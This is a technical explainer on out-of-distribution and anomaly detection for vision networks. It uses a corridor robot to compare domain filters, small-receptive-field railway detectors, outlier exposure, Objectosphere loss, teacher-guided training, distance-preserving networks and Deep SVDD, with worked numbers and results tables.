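*Domain Feature Collapse* predicts from theory that single-domain training discards information about the setting, and proposes a frozen network as the remedy. Its *domain filter* first computes one list of DINOv2 features for the whole picture and measures its distance from those of the 50 nearest training pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training pictures fall within, the filter treats the picture as coming from another domain. Otherwise, the picture gets an ordinary anomaly score computed from the classifier's own features.

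The next table shows why one stage isn't enough. It gives averages over ten single-domain datasets, using nearest-neighbour distance as the score throughout. The figures are FPR@95, but this group reverses the usual definition and reports the share of normal pictures flagged.

| Features used | New classes, same domain | Pictures from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
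| Trained ResNet-50 alone | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Frozen features separated microscope pictures from photographs almost perfectly, but were poor at telling a new class of tissue from the known ones. The trained features were somewhat better at this. Combining the two as stages kept most of the advantage of each, though 64.3% is still a bad result. The filter helped less when the second stage used the Mahalanobis distance, reducing the figure for other domains only from 16.2% to 11.8%.

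A few odd training pictures can distort the threshold. In an eleventh dataset, the rock photographs, pictures such as a marble countertop pushed it so high that the two-stage detector flagged 52.5% of normal pictures. The frozen features alone had an FPR@95 of 6.6%, so they were not the cause. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training pictures instead of 99% reduced the share of normal pictures flagged to 27.9%. But the same change would roughly double the robot's false alarms, from 1% to 2% of normal frames.

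### Is the box a new domain or a new class?

A box in a familiar corridor is closer to the 79.7% case. The camera, lights and walls are the same as in training, so a check on the whole picture should find that the domain hasn't changed. The box may even be harder to detect than a new class of tissue, because the tissue fills the picture. If the engineers enlarged a 200×200 frame to 224×224 for DINOv2, a box 24 pixels wide in the original frame would still cover only roughly 1.4% of the picture. Sending the picture on to the second stage wouldn't help, since that stage relies on classifier features that may no longer represent the box.

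If the engineers score small patches instead of whole pictures, a patch filled with cardboard has no walls or lights to make it look familiar, and its nearest neighbours among the clear patches are pieces of floor and door. We don't know whether it would stand out as clearly as a photograph does among microscope pictures, because *Domain Feature Collapse* tested only whole pictures. The field and factory detectors, which scored local features, give some reason to think it might.

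The two kinds of check could therefore serve different purposes on the robot. A filter on the whole frame could detect a covered lens or a delivery to the wrong building. The engineers could apply patch scores from the frozen network only to the part of the floor that the robot is about to cross, so a new poster on the wall wouldn't trigger an alarm. Both checks would produce false alarms, so if the engineers can tolerate one an hour in total, they might set each threshold to allow one every two hours.

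## Training so that unfamiliar objects stay visible

The alarms described so far take the trained classifier as it is. If the paired test shows that the robot's network loses the box in its deep layers, the engineers can also change the training that caused the loss. Researchers have tried four kinds of change:

| Change to training | What it requires | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Judge small patches separately | pictures of other things | a small extra network, and the position of the floor in each frame |
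| Show the network other objects | pictures of those objects | none |
| Imitate a broadly trained network | that network, during training only | none |
| Preserve distances between pictures | suitable layers | little |

### Judging small patches of track

A network with a large receptive field can learn that whatever lies between two rails is track, because this is true in every obstacle-free picture. It may then label a suitcase as track because of the rails on either side. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, by a team at ETH Zurich, avoids this by using a shallow network with a receptive field of only 21 pixels.

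Suppose the suitcase covers 40×40 pixels. A 21-pixel field centred on any of the suitcase's middle 400 pixels contains only suitcase, so the network's output for those pixels has to be based on the suitcase's own texture. A 51-pixel field would always include some of the surroundings.

The team trained the network as follows:

1. Cut 26,810 crops of 224×224 pixels from the obstacle-free training pictures of RailSem19.
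2. Label the track pixels "railway" and ignore the rest of each crop.
3. Add about 1.28 million crops from ImageNet and label every pixel in them "background".
4. Train the network to choose between the two labels for each pixel.

In use, the system must already know where the track is, which the team assumes it can work out from a map and the train's position. A pixel that should be track but gets the label "background" counts as anomalous. The system then finds areas dense with such pixels and takes their centre as the obstacle's position.

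The team tested this on the pasted obstacles of FishyRails:

| Method | AUROC over pixels |
|---|---|
| Student and teacher networks | 0.594 |
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.686 |
| Autoencoder, structural similarity | 0.737 |
| DeepLabV3, a much deeper segmentation network | 0.817 |
| Shallow network, 21-pixel field | 0.926 |

The difference was larger for locating obstacles. The shallow network had an F1 of 0.863, against 0.535 for DeepLabV3, which tended to label obstacles confidently as railway. The team concludes that a small receptive field is important, but its own comparison of field sizes gives only limited support for this:

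| Receptive field (pixels) | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.921 | 0.836 |
| 21 | 0.926 | 0.863 |
| 29 | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| 35 | 0.925 | 0.839 |
| 51 | 0.927 | 0.832 |

AUROC hardly changes between receptive fields of 13 and 51 pixels, and F1 varies by only 0.03. Even the 51-pixel version is far ahead of DeepLabV3. Performance could drop somewhere between 51 pixels and DeepLabV3's much larger receptive field, or the shallow method's training on ImageNet pictures may explain much of the gap. The paper is unclear about whether DeepLabV3 was trained on these pictures too. It describes DeepLabV3 only as trained on obstacle-free railway images, which suggests that it wasn't, but also states that this baseline mirrors the shallow method except for its depth and receptive field, which suggests that it was.

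Training DeepLabV3 both with and without the ImageNet pictures would settle this. The same comparison isn't possible for the shallow network in its present form, because those pictures are its only examples of "background". If it trained on track pixels alone, it could get a perfect score by labeling every pixel "railway".

The ImageNet pictures also make the obstacles less unfamiliar. ImageNet has many categories of dogs, birds, cars and boats, and FishyRails uses objects from PASCAL, which has the same kinds. The result shows that the network can detect obstacles without training on pictures of them on a track, but not how well it would detect kinds of object that are also missing from ImageNet.

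The team also tried to restore some context by having an autoencoder redraw the track without the obstacle. A network with a small receptive field then marks where the redrawn picture differs in meaning from the original. This version had the best AUROC, 0.936, but a slightly lower F1 of 0.838. In this version, a larger receptive field did reduce F1, to 0.782 at 51 pixels. The redrawn picture prevented some false alarms on sand and grass, which the purely local network had rarely or never encountered between rails. Redrawing failed when an obstacle filled too much of the frame, but the local network still worked. The team suggests that the simpler local version may be preferable where safety matters.

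The corridor robot can't steer with a 21-pixel field, because telling "left" from "right" requires the layout of the whole corridor. The engineers could instead add a small branch to the classifier's third layer and train the branch to separate floor from everything else. If the network is built like PilotNet, the field at that layer is 29 pixels. They would still need to know which pixels should be floor, and an unfamiliar floor covering would also trigger the alarm, just as sand did on the railway.

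### Showing the network other objects

In the linear model, the weight for a box gets no gradient because no training picture contains a box. Adding pictures of unfamiliar objects to the training set removes that cause, but the engineers then have to choose the correct output for those pictures.

The simplest choice is a *background class*, which would be a fourth label for the robot, meaning "none of these". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that this forces all unknown things into one region of the final features, even those that closely resemble a known class. They propose the *Entropic Open-Set loss*, which keeps the original labels and trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly over them for every added picture:

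loss = −(1/C) × Σ ln pᵢ

where C is the number of labels and pᵢ is the probability of label i. If the robot's network gives an added picture probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss is 3.08. It reaches its minimum of 1.10 when all three are 1/3. The known pictures keep their usual cross-entropy loss.

Their second proposal, the *Objectosphere loss*, also controls the length of the final feature vector, F:

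- for a known picture, add λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for an added picture, add λ × ‖F‖²

The constant ξ is the minimum length of F that training aims for on known pictures, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With ξ at 50 and λ at 1, a picture of a clear corridor adds 100 to the loss if its F has a length of 40, and nothing if the length is 60. An added picture whose F has a length of 5 adds 25. If F shrinks to zero and the last layer has no bias terms, every logit is zero and all classes get equal probability.

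The Objectosphere loss trains the network to respond less to the whole picture when it contains an unfamiliar object, rather than trying to preserve the object's features as the other changes do. An alarm can use that drop just as well. In a small network trained on handwritten digits without this loss, the final feature vectors had an average length of 32 for unknown characters and 95 for digits. With the loss, the lengths were 2 and 77.

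The next table shows the extent of the benefit. Each figure is the share of known pictures that the network accepts and labels correctly when the threshold lets through 1% of the unknown ones. The first column is for the digit network, with Latin letters as the added pictures. The other two are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100's category groups as the added pictures.

| Training | Devanagari characters | House numbers | Other half of CIFAR-100 |
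|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 46.0% | 23.4% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 48.0% | 34.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8% | 42.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 50.7% | 36.0% |

Training with letters as the unfamiliar examples gave very good protection against characters from another alphabet. Training with photographs of some categories gave modest protection against photographs of other categories, and one of the new losses did worse than ordinary training against house numbers. Multiplying the softmax score by the feature length raised the Objectosphere results for the ResNet to 54.5% and 43.3%.

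Dhamija and colleagues also found that adding letters to the training data protected the digit network against CIFAR photographs, but adding CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. They attribute this to letters resembling digits much more than CIFAR photographs do. They add that this fits the known importance of hard negatives, which are added examples that closely resemble the known classes.

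For the corridor robot, the hard examples would be images of corridors with objects in them. ImageNet photographs of boxes, sofas and dogs look nothing like a corridor, so a network could learn to reject them by checking for walls. Whole photographs may have worked on the railway because, within 21 pixels, part of a dog on a track looks much like part of a dog in a garden. A whole-frame classifier would need training images with objects pasted into its own corridors, and the controls for traces of pasting described earlier.

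*Outlier exposure* is the general name for training a detector with examples of anomalies. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, tried it on a robot patrolling corridors. An autoencoder first compresses each frame to 128 numbers. A second network, called Real-NVP, then estimates how likely those numbers are among normal frames and gives unlikely ones a high anomaly score. Outlier exposure adds a loss for each pair of a normal and an anomalous frame:

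max(0, γ + normal score − anomalous score)

With γ at 100, as in the experiments, a normal frame that scores 120 and an anomalous frame that scores 180 give a loss of 40. The loss falls to zero once the anomalous frame's score reaches 220.

Using all 18,201 anomalous training frames raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. Using 64 frames alone raised it to 0.75, and the gain levelled off after about 1,000 frames. Detection improved mostly for the kinds of anomaly included in training. When Mantegazza and colleagues left some kinds out, detection of those kinds got no worse, but it improved slightly only when training included more than six other kinds.

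Part of the reason may be that the first-stage autoencoder trained only on normal frames, not on the outliers, and its weights stayed fixed afterwards. If it discards a screw while compressing the frame, training the second stage cannot recover it.

For comparison, they also trained a classifier to tell which of three environments a frame came from, exposed it to the same anomalies, and used its uncertainty as the score. Its AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing. They suggest that many of the anomalies did not make the environment any harder to recognise. The corridor robot could have the same problem, because a box need not make a corridor's direction harder to recognise. However, they tested only one design of this classifier and trained it only once.

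### Imitating a broadly trained network

If the engineers have no suitable pictures of objects, they can draw on a network that has already learned from a broad range of images. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed *teacher-guided training*, which uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher while the classifier learns. For each training picture:

1. Compute the teacher's features and subtract their average over the training set.
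2. Remove the directions along which the teacher's class averages differ. What remains, r, describes the picture apart from its class.
3. Pass the classifier's final features, z, through a small extra network, h, that tries to predict r.
4. Train the classifier and the extra network together with

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (1 − cos(angle between h(z) and r))

Suppose the teacher has three features, the classes differ only in the first, and a picture's features are (3, 1, 2) after step 1. Then r is (0, 1, 2). If h(z) is (0, 2, 1), the cosine is 4/5 and the extra loss is 0.2 when λ is 1. Training can reduce this loss only if the final features keep information that the class label doesn't need. After training, the engineers discard the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

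The table gives average results for a ResNet-50 on the eight single-domain datasets. FPR@95 is again the share of normal pictures flagged. The ViM score combines the logits with the size of the component of the features outside their main directions.

| Score | Other domains: ordinary | Other domains: guided | New classes: ordinary | New classes: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
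| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Highest softmax probability | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |

For other domains, Yang and colleagues report reductions of 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 for ViM and 12.87 for the nearest-neighbour score. Their table, however, gives 12.27 for the nearest-neighbour score.

The final features also spread over more directions in most datasets. Their effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 for Colon and from 4.5 to 47.0 for Yoga, but fell from 79.0 to 64.9 for Garbage. Classification accuracy improved or barely changed on seven datasets (on Rock, it rose from 66.5% to 74.2%), but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on Yoga.

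The right value of λ depends on the anomaly score. On other domains in the satellite dataset, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the error of one logit-based score, ReAct, from 36% to 15%. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the error of another, SCALE, from 10% to 24%. The engineers would need some anomalies to choose λ.

The choice of teacher also matters. When the classifier was a DINOv2, guidance lowered the Mahalanobis figure only from 22.30% to 21.46%, probably because the teacher provided little new information. As in *Domain Feature Collapse*, a frozen DINOv2 used directly as the detector did very well on other domains (1.09% error) but badly on new classes (81.21%).

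A box in a corridor is more like a new class than another domain, and on new classes even the best result with guidance has false alarms on 59% of normal pictures. Yang and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved. One possible reason follows from the zero-gradient argument. The teacher may have features that respond to cardboard, but if every training corridor is clear, those features stay almost constant and r contains almost no information about boxes. The classifier learns to keep what varies between clear corridors, such as lighting and floor texture. Some of the features it keeps could happen to respond to a box, but the loss doesn't require it. Applying the guidance to patches, or to corridors with pasted objects, would be a more direct test, but the paper does neither.

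### Preserving distances between pictures

The last change tries to ensure that different pictures always get different features, whatever they show. The usual condition, called *bi-Lipschitz*, is

K₁ × d(a, b) ≤ d(f(a), f(b)) ≤ K₂ × d(a, b)

where d is a distance, a and b are two pictures, f(a) and f(b) are their features, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit stops the features from changing wildly after a tiny change in the picture. Using only an upper limit can make things worse. According to *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), a smaller upper limit concentrates the features more tightly and so increases collapse.

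A common way to get both limits is to combine residual connections with *spectral normalisation*. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change. Spectral normalisation scales down the weights in g so that they can't multiply any difference by more than a chosen factor. If g as a whole multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c, the block multiplies that distance by between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, four blocks in a row multiply it by between 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

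The guarantee requires c to be below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues use 3 in their method, DUE, because it was the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The lower limit is then no longer positive, so the guarantee no longer holds. They also acknowledge that the layers that shrink the feature maps break the condition.

DUE feeds the constrained features into a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers was 0.958, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network of the same type. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary network, and training took only about 3% longer. The unconstrained version mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of 0.876, used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, so it differs from DUE in architecture as well as in lacking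 the constraint.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, showed that the Gaussian process was unnecessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with the same two ingredients, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features and flags pictures whose features fall in regions of low density. On the same test, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the softmax entropy of an unconstrained network, and the two networks had almost the same accuracy. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 reached only 0.594, but softmax entropy reached 0.507, about the same as guessing. Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone may explain part of the gain.

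Later tests support that suspicion. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the residual connections accounted for most of the reduction in collapse. The full constraint could improve detection on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but brought no significant improvement on more complex ones. It also made classifiers less accurate when conditions differed from those in training. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) sets the two limits directly instead of relying on spectral normalisation, and reports better detection. Its test used small greyscale pictures of clothes, digits and letters, so it doesn't show whether detection also improves on harder tasks.

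Residual connections alone are not enough to prevent collapse on single-domain data. Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks had them and still collapsed on six of eight datasets.

A suitable distance is also hard to choose for data with as many dimensions as pictures, as *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out. If a box changes 24×24 pixels of a clear frame by 60 brightness levels each, the Euclidean distance between the two frames is √576 × 60 = 1,440. If a cloud darkens all 200×200 pixels by 10 levels, the distance is √40,000 × 10 = 2,000. A network that preserved these distances perfectly would respond more to the cloud than to the box. It would keep the box's signal, but an alarm would still have to separate that signal from ordinary changes.

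### When a detector trained on clear frames collapses

Engineers might try to avoid the classifier's problem by training a separate detector that has no steering labels. This can fail in the same way. Deep SVDD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to place the features of all normal pictures close to one point, c, by minimising the average of

‖f(x) − c‖²

The method flags an input as an anomaly if the network's output for it is far from c. However, the network can also reach zero loss by outputting c for every input. The distance is then always zero, even for a box, so the method can never flag an anomaly.

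Deep SVDD has three safeguards against this:

- **A fixed centre.** The engineers compute c before training, usually as the average output for normal pictures, and keep it away from zero. If training could move c, it could set both c and all the weights to zero.
- **No bias terms.** A layer with a bias can output c with all its weights at zero.
- **No bounded activation functions in the hidden layers.** A sigmoid, for example, stays close to 1 for any large positive input, so the next layer could use it as a constant in place of a bias.

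These restrictions rule out the simplest constant solutions but don't force the network to respond to a box. In a corridor, the grey floor is nearly constant and could replace the missing bias, as it did in the linear model. The network could then produce c from a patch of floor and ignore the rest of the picture. Mantegazza and colleagues cite an experiment on a legged robot in which Deep SVDD came third, behind Real-NVP and an ordinary autoencoder that used the same encoder.

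MOCCA, a multi-layer variant, first trains an autoencoder to rebuild normal pictures, which requires its features to retain a lot of detail. It then discards the half that does the rebuilding and trains the rest to bring normal features close to a separate centre at each of several layers. The anomaly score combines the distances at all of these layers, so a box can raise the score through a shallow layer even if the last layer doesn't respond to it. However, the second stage still trains every chosen layer to reduce variation, so training for too long could weaken the response in all of them. The engineers can check this by running the paired test before and after the second stage.

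### Repeating the paired test

Accuracy on clear corridors can't show whether any of these changes worked. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* illustrates this with two small networks that perform equally well on a toy problem, although only one has collapsed features.

The engineers should therefore repeat the paired test on the retrained network, using the same pairs of pictures. They also have to remeasure the normal difference between clear drives, because retraining changes that too. If teacher guidance doubled the network's responses to both the box and changes in lighting, the ratio would stay the same and the box would be no easier to detect.

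They should also retrain the original network without the change, starting from new random weights, since the ratios can differ between two runs of the same training. The test needs objects from the added set as well as kinds held back from it. Here are constructed ratios at layer 5 for a network trained with boxes pasted into corridors:

| Pasted into the clear scene | Original network | Retrained without the change | Retrained with pasted boxes |
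|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Ladder | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Piece of the same floor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The low ratio for the pasted floor shows that the network isn't simply responding to traces of pasting. The change worked for boxes, which are now familiar to the network, but the network still loses ladders. Their ratio rose only from about 0.2 to 0.4, which is still less than the normal variation between clear drives.

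A higher ratio for ladders would justify one more test, on staged obstacles of kinds the engineers never used in training or tuning. They should check the logits if the change is meant to alter the steering output. If it is meant to support an alarm, they should set the threshold again using clear frames run through the retrained network, then count how many obstacles the alarm catches before the robot reaches its stopping distance.
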